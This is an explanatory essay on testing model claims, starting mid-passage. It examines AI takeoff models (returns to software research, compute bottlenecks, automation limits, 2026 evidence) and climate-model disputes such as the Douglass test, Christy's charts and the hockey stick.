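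A single data point is even weaker evidence. AI Futures Project compares GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes with its forecast's starting value of 15 minutes. The doubling time is about seven months if the count starts with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The project gets about four months by starting on April 1, when it published its forecasting model, but it counts April 1 to August 7 as 3.2 months. The interval is 4.2 months, so the result should be a little over five. Even with this correction, moving the starting date by five weeks changes the doubling time by more than a month.

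We can use the formula to estimate how long a test would take. If an exponential and a superexponential with a = 0.1 start from the same horizon, and both take 89 days to double the first time, their horizons differ by 9% after six months. After a year they differ by a factor of 1.9, which is still within the error that METR attributes to its choice of tasks. After 18 months the factor is between seven and eight, which would be hard to miss.

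METR's task suite could not have given reliable measurements for another 18 months. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was already less than half a doubling below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The 80% horizon is several times shorter, which leaves more room, but not enough to tell the curves apart. Kokotajlo had already worried that if METR gave up measuring by 2027, nobody might be able to distinguish a horizon heading for infinity from one on a steady exponential. The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should help. A press summary of that update describes growth on checkable coding tasks as exponential, which seems to conflict with Redwood Research's claim, though journalists often use the word for anything that grows fast.

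The superexponential curve describes horizon doublings that get inherently easier, but a clear upward bend in a chart of horizons against dates wouldn't establish that this is happening. AI that speeds up AI research would produce the same bend. Separating the two effects would require plotting horizons against effective compute, and AI companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to do that.

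## Checking an objection to the feedback assumption in a takeoff model

Takeoff models estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. They all contain a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and that research makes AI better. Few critics deny that the loop exists, since AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it. They disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower to reach, which depends on a ratio that nobody has measured well.

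### When feedback accelerates progress

Call the level of AI software A. If better methods double the amount of research that AI can do on the same chips, A has doubled. Call research effort R. Most takeoff models take their central equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ only sets the time scale, while λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless effort rises.

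While people do the research, a company can keep progress steady by hiring. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed number of chips, every software improvement enlarges the AI workforce, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates only if r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

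The table compares two cases with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Time for two doublings | 11.6 months | 12.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 5.6 years | 21 years |

A modest change in λ turns a slowdown into a runaway, and almost nothing in the first year would show which was happening. The ratio r, however, determines only whether doublings get faster or slower. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler.

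### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early formal version of the loop. It tracked spending on chips, chip quality and software quality together, with AI gradually taking over research tasks. It contained a parameter error that came to light later. In 2025 Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, focused on software. A fast loop would probably start there, because a company can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips need factories. Forethought's model holds computing power fixed and begins when AI can do all AI research. Its results depend mainly on how much research speeds up at that moment, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

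The AI Futures Model of December 2025 also covers the years before full automation. It treats coding and research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) as separate abilities, and it includes computing power for experiments as an input to research. These additions address some objections to the simple equation, but they require estimating more numbers.

### How well anyone knows r

Nobody observes λ or β directly, but we can use the equation to estimate r without them. If software has improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

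Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency, the useful output per unit of computing, grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the natural logarithms of those figures, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of about 1.07. Lowering r by only 6% would end the acceleration.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* announced an early set of estimates from Epoch AI, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer ones in 2025. The table gives the values that Tadepalli lists.

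| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Epoch AI's group, 2024) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

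Four of the five ranges include 1. The choice of what to count as progress affects r even more than these ranges suggest. One of the figures behind Tadepalli's average is based on falling prices for a fixed level of performance, and implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another, by Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help at every scale of training, and implies growth of about 9% a year. Dividing each by the same staff growth gives r = 1.4 and r = 0.1. The staff figures also start in late 2022 and the price figures in April 2024, a mismatch Tadepalli acknowledges.

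Defenders of fast takeoff tend to use the higher estimates. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited. But their calculation depends on r keeping a value inferred from years when people did nearly all the work, and nobody has yet seen whether it does.

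The objection that r is uncertain is therefore correct, but it doesn't favour slow takeoff, because the same evidence allows values well above 1. A critic who concludes that the feedback loop will die out needs a reason to prefer the low estimates, and usually cites computing power.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of experiments

The simple equation treats research as if it consisted only of thinking, but testing an idea about training usually requires training a model. Adding a million AI researchers would not add chips for these experiments, and running the researchers would itself use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments, and only 10% for the final training of models it released.

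How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies when the number of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, cleverer or more numerous researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still r > 1.
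- If σ equals 1, extra labour helps only in proportion to labour's share of research costs, and r times that share must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates without end only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The middle case matches an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, r would have to exceed 3, and no central estimate in the table does.

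To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If K is research computing, L is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing, their basic equation is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Fitted to 27 company-years, it gave σ = 2.58, which implies that labour easily replaces computing. They then assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the best current models, and measured computing in those units. This gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

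The estimates conflict because computing got much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale got more expensive relative to wages. As computing got cheaper, companies bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if it were replacing people. But they also spent a growing share of their budgets on computing even as these experiments got more expensive, as we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

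Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They note that this amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant, and that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They call the result qualitatively similar and don't discuss the fact that 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line in their own theory, though the two values can't be distinguished statistically with their data. Critics who quote only the estimate near zero and defenders who quote only 2.58 are each omitting the paper's other main estimate.

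Researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs. Better AI might extrapolate further, but this ability would have to keep improving. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, a fixed skill at extrapolation raises the number of useful experiments once and leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. More efficient software doesn't obviously help either, because it improves the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

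Computing power could also limit progress if most new methods help only in larger training runs. The very low efficiency figure from Gundlach and colleagues supports this possibility. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the figure, which is that companies looked for methods that suited larger models because they were building larger models all along. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods.

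### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour raises output at most tenfold, once all the people have moved to the remaining tenth. The ceiling is higher if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. In the model that Tadepalli uses, research output can rise at most by a factor of

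1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − τ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and τ measures how far tasks can stand in for one another. With α = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 at τ = 0 and about 370 at τ = 0.61. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the central value, but it comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, and nobody has measured τ inside an AI company.

The ceiling keeps rising as long as AI keeps taking over tasks. Acceleration can therefore continue without full automation if AI is fast enough both at taking over the remaining tasks and at becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and gets 3.45 for taking over tasks and the 1.07 mentioned above for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, the condition on tasks held in 85%, the condition on efficiency in 56%, and both together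 in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments.

The 3.45 looks generous. Tadepalli has no list of research tasks, so the estimate uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. Someone who thinks AI lacks judgement rather than stamina won't find this persuasive.

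Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check. By the company's count, its AI did 1% of research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only from a distance. Chan and colleagues report that the figure was 26% by August. The share that needed closer human involvement fell by about a quarter, while the horizon method would predict a fall of roughly two thirds. Putting the slower rate into Tadepalli's formula gives a return of about 1 instead of 3.45. This is only five months of data from one company, and work that AI does with little supervision is a stricter measure than work it could do. Even so, the condition that looked safe may be about as close to its threshold as the other one.

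AI might also make the easy improvements and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of a company's training computing, and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and name several prominent researchers who think agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit.

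METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already sped up the training 33-fold in 82 steps. METR had six AI models continue from a March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements.

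### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the strength of the loop as it is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × ε × 6.5 > 1

where ε is the proportional increase in research effort that one extra index point brings, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They take r to be 1, so each point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

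To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is less than the loop requires. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower.

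The conclusion is easy to overturn with other published numbers. With r = 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the requirement drops to 8% and the loop passes. It also passes if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, which is 19% per point. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, too low to pass. The paper notes that the effect of each extra point has probably been growing. Two of its authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

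Measurements of the overall pace of progress are no easier to interpret. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate had a wide range, so the two findings may not conflict. Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that r exceeds 1. If AI makes researchers twice as fast but then gives them no further speedup, progress doubles in speed once and continues at that rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

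Reports of heavy AI use inside the companies support both sides. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from a later OpenAI report, posted by the programmer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues treat the hundredfold growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But it is also an increase in effort, which belongs in the denominator of r. If effort rose sharply while progress sped up only modestly, returns are diminishing. Naam reads the companies' data as showing that practical ability lags well behind the benchmarks, which would fit diminishing returns, though he was not estimating r.

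Company leaders contradict each other about whether AI has begun to improve itself, partly because they define self-improvement differently. METR lists Elon Musk among those who count any feedback from AI to AI research as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which co-founder Jack Clark helped write, reserves the term for AI that develops its successors without people. Leaders using these different definitions can give opposite answers and both be right.

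Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agree on the narrower question of whether the loop sustains itself. In a paper they co-wrote with Chan and others, they say the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement isn't a second measurement.

### Which objections a measurement could settle

| Objection | Useful measurement | Result that would count against the objection |
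|---|---|---|
| r is too low | Efficiency growth inside the companies, with spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | r clearly above 1 by several methods |
| Experiments will limit progress | Research output of teams with randomly assigned amounts of AI labour and computing | AI labour keeps raising output when computing stays fixed |
| Some tasks resist automation | A fixed list of research tasks, with a regular record of which ones AI completes | The share that needs people keeps shrinking at a steady rate |
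| AI only finds easy improvements | Results at rising budgets on an already well-optimised problem | Returns hold up as the budget rises |

Efficiency is the most valuable of these to measure. Tadepalli calculates that knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The companies could publish much of what outsiders need, including the computing used to train models since 2024 and how they divide research spending. Randomised trials would cost more. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

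Some doubt would remain, because a value of r from today's mixed teams might not hold after full automation, and AI might be able to do next year a task it can't do this year. But a critic who says that limited computing power will stop the loop is making a claim about σ, and can say in advance which result would change their mind. Someone who says only that an unknown bottleneck will appear hasn't named anything to measure, and can ask for more proof after every study. The same goes for a defender who answers every measured bottleneck by saying that a sufficiently clever AI would find a way round it.

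## Checking a claim that a model disagrees with observations

Critics of takeoff models often argue about quantities that nobody has measured, while critics of climate models more often have measurements and say that the models don't match them. Checking that claim takes more than comparing two sets of numbers, because the model and the measurement are both uncertain, and somebody has to decide how big a difference counts as a disagreement. Climate scientists and their critics have fought over that decision for decades, and they have published enough detail for outsiders to see where each side went wrong.

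### Too little warming above the tropics

When the tropics warm, the air several kilometres up should warm more than the surface, because moist air rises and its water vapour condenses, releasing heat high in the atmosphere. Climate models reproduce this amplification, but early satellite and weather-balloon records didn't show it. Some showed the tropical troposphere (roughly the lowest 16 kilometres of air) cooling slightly.

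In December 2007, David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer published a statistical test of the mismatch and concluded that models and observations disagreed significantly. Singer also claimed that the result falsified human-caused greenhouse warming.

Their test averaged the warming trends from 22 models and calculated the standard error of the average, which measures how precisely the average is known. An observed trend more than two standard errors away counted as a disagreement. Suppose that 26 simulations have trends averaging 0.20°C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√25, or 0.02, so the test accepts observed trends between 0.16 and 0.24. An observed trend of 0.12 fails, even though it is less than one standard deviation below the average and about five of the 26 simulations would probably have lower trends.

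Comparing observations with the average of many model runs can mislead, because the real climate has its own weather and averaging removes almost all of it from the models. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise or lower a twenty-year trend considerably depending on when it happens. *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (Santer, Thorne and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with five runs of one Japanese model that had the same physics and greenhouse gases and differed only in their starting conditions. The trends for 1979 to 1999 ranged from 0.04 to 0.37°C per decade.

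More simulations make the problem worse. Suppose the model is perfect, so that the real climate behaves exactly like one more run of it. With the average and spread from the example, and a bell-shaped distribution of trends, the test performs like this:

| Number of simulations | Observed trends the test accepts (°C per decade) | Chance of rejecting a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 70% |
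| 101 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 84% |
| 10,001 | 0.198 to 0.202 | 98% |

A sound test at this level would reject a perfect model about 5% of the time. RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007), a post by a group of climate scientists, made the argument within days after the paper appeared. Santer and colleagues then confirmed it with random temperature series that resembled the satellite data but had no underlying trend. They treated one series as the observations and the rest as models, and applied the Douglass test. The test found a significant disagreement 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100.

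### The corrected test

Santer and colleagues repaired the test by adding the uncertainty of the observed trend. Let M be the average modelled trend, s the standard deviation of the trends across n models, O the observed trend and e its standard error. The corrected statistic is

d = (M − O) / √(s²/n + e²)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as a significant disagreement. The Douglass test is the same formula without e.

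The calculation of e has to allow for the fact that a warm month usually follows a warm month. Because of this, the 252 months between January 1979 and December 1999 carry much less information than 252 independent readings would. For one of the satellite records, the correlation between successive months, once the trend is removed, is 0.884. The effective number of readings is then 252 × (1 − 0.884)/(1 + 0.884), or about 16. Using this number instead of 252 makes e 0.13°C per decade, more than four times the naive value. The observed trend of 0.12 in the example then gives d = 0.6, which is far too small to indicate a disagreement.

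The corrected test rejected at close to the intended rate on random data. It showed no significant disagreement between the real satellite trends for 1979 to 1999 and the model average.

That result is weaker than it looks, because a model can pass the test and still be quite wrong. Of the two main satellite records, the one from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) shows less warming. With its numbers for the lower troposphere in the formula, the tropics would have had to cool by almost 0.1°C per decade before the test registered a disagreement with models that warm by 0.2°C per decade.

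Comparing observations with the full spread of the models, as RealClimate had done, can also make the test too easy to pass. A reader called viento reasonably objected in the comments that anyone could widen the spread by adding bad models, until no observation could fall outside it. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller who writes for the site, responded by repeating the comparison with only the nine models whose surface warming roughly matched the observations. At a height of about nine kilometres, the balloon data he used were still within the models' range. At about five and a half kilometres, they were just outside it, though the error bars overlapped. Schmidt thought this left the conclusion unchanged.

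Santer and colleagues also ran a stricter test, on the difference between surface warming and warming aloft. El Niño affects both, so much of its effect cancels out and smaller discrepancies become visible. The result depended on the satellite record. With data from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a company in California, the corrected test found no significant disagreement for any of four surface records. With UAH data, it found a significant disagreement for all four. The paper's headline claim that no serious discrepancy remained therefore relies on trusting RSS more. Santer and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. Other new satellite and balloon records agreed better with RSS, and the UAH data showed amplification from month to month and year to year but not over decades, which no known mechanism explains. These are decent reasons, but Santer and colleagues admit that they don't settle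 which record is better.

### Ten more years of data

The other weakness was that Santer and colleagues ended their comparison in 1999, because most of the model runs ended then, although satellite data were available through 2007. Stephen McIntyre, who runs Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate research, and the economist Ross McKitrick repeated the corrected test with observations up to June 2009. Their paper, *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere* (2009), assumed that the modelled trends continued unchanged after 1999, which Santer and colleagues had themselves called reasonable.

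| Satellite record | Douglass test, to 1999 | Corrected test, to 1999 | Corrected test, to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS, lower troposphere | 2.25 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| RSS, mid-troposphere | 2.48 | 0.44 | 1.41 |
| UAH, lower troposphere | 7.16 | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| UAH, mid-troposphere | 6.78 | 1.19 | 2.72 |

With the extra decade, both UAH comparisons became significant and neither RSS comparison did. The UAH trend for the lower troposphere barely changed, going from 0.060 to 0.051°C per decade. The significance changed mostly because more data made the same gap harder to attribute to El Niño. McIntyre and McKitrick checked that the result also held with data ending in 2007, so it didn't depend on a cool 2008. A journal rejected their comment on the Santer paper, but the calculation is sound within its limits, and McKitrick and others published a related analysis in 2010.

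Neither the original test nor the repaired one supports Singer's conclusion. Amplification comes from moist air and doesn't depend on what warms the surface. RealClimate shows two runs of a NASA model, one with doubled carbon dioxide and one with a sun 2% brighter, and the warming above the tropics is nearly the same in both. If amplification were missing, that would count equally against the sun as the cause. The two runs differ in the stratosphere, the next layer up, which cools when carbon dioxide doubles and warms under a brighter sun. The real stratosphere has been cooling, partly because of ozone loss. Blaming the sun instead of greenhouse gases would therefore leave the disputed mismatch in the lower layer unresolved and add a worse one in the stratosphere.

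### Christy's charts

John Christy, one of Douglass's co-authors, produces the UAH satellite record with Roy Spencer and has made the best-known charts comparing models with observations. In testimony to a US House committee, Christy (2016) said that models "clearly over-cook the atmosphere" and complained that governments were using such deficient projections to make policy. His charts compare the average of 102 simulations with temperatures from satellites and balloons, and the model average rises well above the observations.

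Christy (2017) explained in later testimony that he chose the part of the atmosphere from the surface to 50,000 feet because greenhouse warming should be rapid and unambiguous there if scientists understand it well. Climate Feedback's *House Science Hearing on Climate Science* quotes him as saying that the model consensus "fails the test to match the real-world observations by a significant margin".

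In *Comparing models to the satellite datasets*, Gavin Schmidt (2016) lists four faults in the charts: the baseline, inconsistent smoothing, no proper display of the spread between simulations, and no display of the uncertainty in the satellite data. The smoothing fault is minor, because it changes the trends by only a few thousandths of a degree per decade.

The baseline got the most attention. Charts like these show departures from a reference temperature, so whoever draws one has to choose where the lines meet. Schmidt gives a trend of 0.210°C per decade for the models from 1979 to 2015 and 0.072 for UAH, and these trends are the same whichever baseline is used. If the lines meet in 1979, they end up about half a degree apart. If they meet in the middle of the period, they end up a quarter of a degree apart, and the observations start a quarter of a degree above the models.

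Christy compared lining up the series at their start to making all the runners in a race start together. Spencer says that he and Christy first aligned the averages for 1979 to 1983. Aligning 1979 alone would have been worse, because a chance El Niño that year would shift a whole line. They later fitted a straight trend to each series and made the trend lines meet at the start, so that every year of data helps set the starting point. This is a sensible way to deal with an unusual first year, though Schmidt knew of nobody else who did it and wasn't sure how to label the axis.

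Climate Audit's *Gavin Schmidt and Reference Period “Trickery”* (2016) reports two facts that are awkward for Christy's critics. Carl Mears of RSS, a long-standing opponent of Christy's, had used almost the same early baseline on his own website so that readers could see the changes more easily. Schmidt had also posted a chart with a 1979 to 1988 baseline, but after someone told him it looked rather like Christy's, he replaced it with one using 1979 to 1998, on which the observations stayed inside the models' range throughout. He returned to the ten-year baseline for his full critique. By the trends above, that baseline makes the final gap about 0.43°C instead of half a degree, a difference too small to be worth arguing about. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments, cites research by Hawkins and Sutton showing that the choice of baseline can noticeably change how accurate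 models appear, and recommends trying several.

The missing uncertainty is a much better objection. In *The true meaning of numbers*, a second RealClimate critique, rasmus (2017) notes that Christy compared an average of 102 simulations with satellite measurements. As in the Douglass test, averaging smooths out the weather variations in the simulations, but the measurements still include them. A reader who sees one smooth line well above the data can't tell whether a fair number of the simulations match the measurements or none do.

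The satellite lines need error bars too. On Schmidt's figures, the RSS trend is 0.129°C per decade, nearly twice the UAH trend, although both groups start from the same kind of satellite instruments. The models warm 2.9 times as fast as UAH but only 1.6 times as fast as RSS. This gap between the records probably explains much of a second dispute. In *New Santer et al. Paper on Satellites vs. Models*, Spencer (2016) contrasts Christy's claim that models warm 2.5 to 3 times too fast with a new estimate of 1.7 by Santer and others, and accuses them of cherry-picking satellite records. Spencer is free to question their choice, but a chart that depends so heavily on its author's own data set should at least show the alternative.

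Some of the gap also comes from the models' inputs. The simulations used real volcanic eruptions and solar output up to 2005 and guesses after that. Schmidt and others found that wrong inputs had made the models' surface temperatures up to 0.1°C too high by 2012. Schmidt expected a similar effect higher in the atmosphere but hadn't yet calculated it. Wrong inputs make the forecast wrong, as the emissions guesses did in old projections, but they aren't an error in the models' physics.

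### The part that survives

Schmidt acknowledges that some of the discrepancy remains after all these corrections. Climate Audit's *Schmidt's Histogram Diagram Doesn't Refute Christy* (2016) argues that Schmidt's chart of trends, read properly, confirms Christy's claim. Mears had written on his website that the observations would mostly fall within the models' range if the models were simulating the past acceptably, and that the global and tropical averages didn't. He attributed this more to wrong inputs, errors in the observations and natural variability than to the models themselves. dana1981 (2017), who calls Christy's chart cherry-picked and full of errors, also accepts that the atmosphere seems to have warmed more slowly since about 2000 than the models predicted.

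The IPCC's 2021 report concluded with medium confidence that models overestimated the warming of the upper tropical troposphere between 1979 and 2014 by at least 0.1°C per decade, partly because the simulated tropical seas warmed too much.

Christy was right that the models show this part of the atmosphere warming too fast, and objecting only to his baseline doesn't answer that point. His charts do make the size of the error look more certain than it is. They also don't support his larger claim that scientists don't understand greenhouse warming well enough to reproduce the past, since most published projections got surface warming about right.

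### Hot models

Mainstream scientists have made a very similar complaint about some of their own newest models. Modelling groups released a new generation between about 2019 and 2021. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined the first 27 of these models and found climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with ten models above 4.5°C. The highest sensitivities arose mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thin out more in those models as the planet warms, letting in more sunlight.

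Other evidence made the highest sensitivity values implausible. Several of the hot models simulated faster warming over recent decades than was observed, and one prominent American model produced an ice age far colder than the geological evidence allows. The IPCC estimated a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4°C from observed warming, ancient climates and the physics of individual feedbacks, without relying on the models' own values. For its 2021 projections of global temperature, it combined the simulations with observed warming and that estimate, instead of reporting a plain average of the simulations, as it had before. This gave the hot models much less influence.

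Many other researchers kept giving all the new models equal weight in their averages. In May 2022 Zeke Hausfather, who had led the study of past projections, and co-authors including Zelinka and Schmidt warned in the journal *Nature* that this would exaggerate the effects of climate change. They suggested that researchers study what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it. Alternatively, researchers could use only the models that warm by 1.4 to 2.2°C by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled.

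The second rule removes models that warm too little as well as those that warm too much. It's useful to check for the same consistency in anyone else who says that models run hot, a claim repeated in the US Energy Department's 2025 climate report. A critic who rejects the hottest models because they fail against observations should be willing to reject the coolest ones on the same grounds, and a critic who keeps only the coolest is picking models rather than testing them. Hausfather and his co-authors also didn't treat excessive warming as proof that a model is useless. A model can get the pace of global warming wrong and still give reasonable rainfall patterns for a world 2°C warmer.

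### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere temperature based on tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. The 1999 reconstruction went back to the year 1000. Its graph became known as the "hockey stick" because it declined slowly for centuries and then rose sharply in the twentieth. The IPCC displayed it prominently in its 2001 report.

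McIntyre and McKitrick found a fault in the statistics and described it most fully in 2005. Mann's team had used principal component analysis to compress many North American tree-ring series into a few common patterns. This standard method ranks patterns by how much of the variation they explain. Analysts normally first subtract each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980.

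This sounds harmless, but it changes which series dominate. If a series has standard deviation σ and its twentieth-century average differs from its long-term average by D, its variation measured from the twentieth-century average is

σ² + D²

A series whose recent level is one standard deviation away from its long-term average therefore seems to have twice its actual variance, while a series with no such shift is unaffected. Hockey-stick shapes rank highest because of how the analyst prepared the data.

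To demonstrate the bias, McIntyre and McKitrick ran the procedure on random series with no trend, in which each year resembled the one before. The leading pattern was nearly always shaped like a hockey stick. Three years later, Santer's team, who were usually McIntyre's opponents, exposed the flaw in the Douglass test in the same way.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute at the request of Congress. It agreed that the procedure was biased and recommended against using it, but found that the bias had little effect on the final temperature curve, because reconstructions that avoided principal components gave similar results. The bias affected an intermediate step. When the averages were subtracted properly in that step, the hockey-stick pattern in the early North American data dropped from first place to fourth. McIntyre and McKitrick kept only two patterns,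 as Mann's team had, and got a much warmer fifteenth century. Mann's side replied that the usual rules would now keep five, which restores the pattern and roughly the original curve. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann later estimated that legitimate corrections raised the early fifteenth century by 0.05 to 0.1°C.

McIntyre and McKitrick said they weren't offering a temperature history of their own, and their criticism of the centring could be right without one. But people who used their work to claim that the fifteenth century was as warm as the late twentieth needed a temperature history to support that claim. The version with the warm fifteenth century failed when Wahl and Ammann tested it against thermometer readings held back from the fitting.

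The committee was more critical of the original claims about certainty. It had high confidence that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period since 1600, but less confidence about the centuries from 900 to 1600. It found it plausible that recent decades were the warmest in a thousand years, and had even less confidence in the claims Mann's team had made about the 1990s and 1998. It also advised against using the bark-damaged pines that much of the disputed pattern depended on. These findings don't support calling the hockey stick a fraud or saying that the committee simply cleared it.

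### Four checks

These disputes suggest four ways to check any claim that a model disagrees with observations. None requires much knowledge of the subject.

1. **Find the error bar and ask what it covers.** It should include the noise in the single real outcome, the error in the measurements and the spread of the model's own results. The standard error of an average covers none of the first two. Then work out how large a mismatch the test could have missed, because a defender's "no significant difference" may only mean that the data were too few.
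2. **Run the test where the answer is known.** Feed it data from a model that is correct by construction and count the rejections. If the critic says that the modeller's method creates a pattern, feed the method noise. This is often the quickest of the four checks, and people on either side can do it without trusting each other.
3. **Change the choices.** Move the first and last years, swap the data set, shift the baseline. If somebody announced the choices before seeing the result, they deserve more trust. If not, the result should at least survive most reasonable alternatives.
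4. **Put the preferred alternative through the same test.** A critic can be right about a flaw without having a better model. But someone who goes on to say what is true instead has made a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

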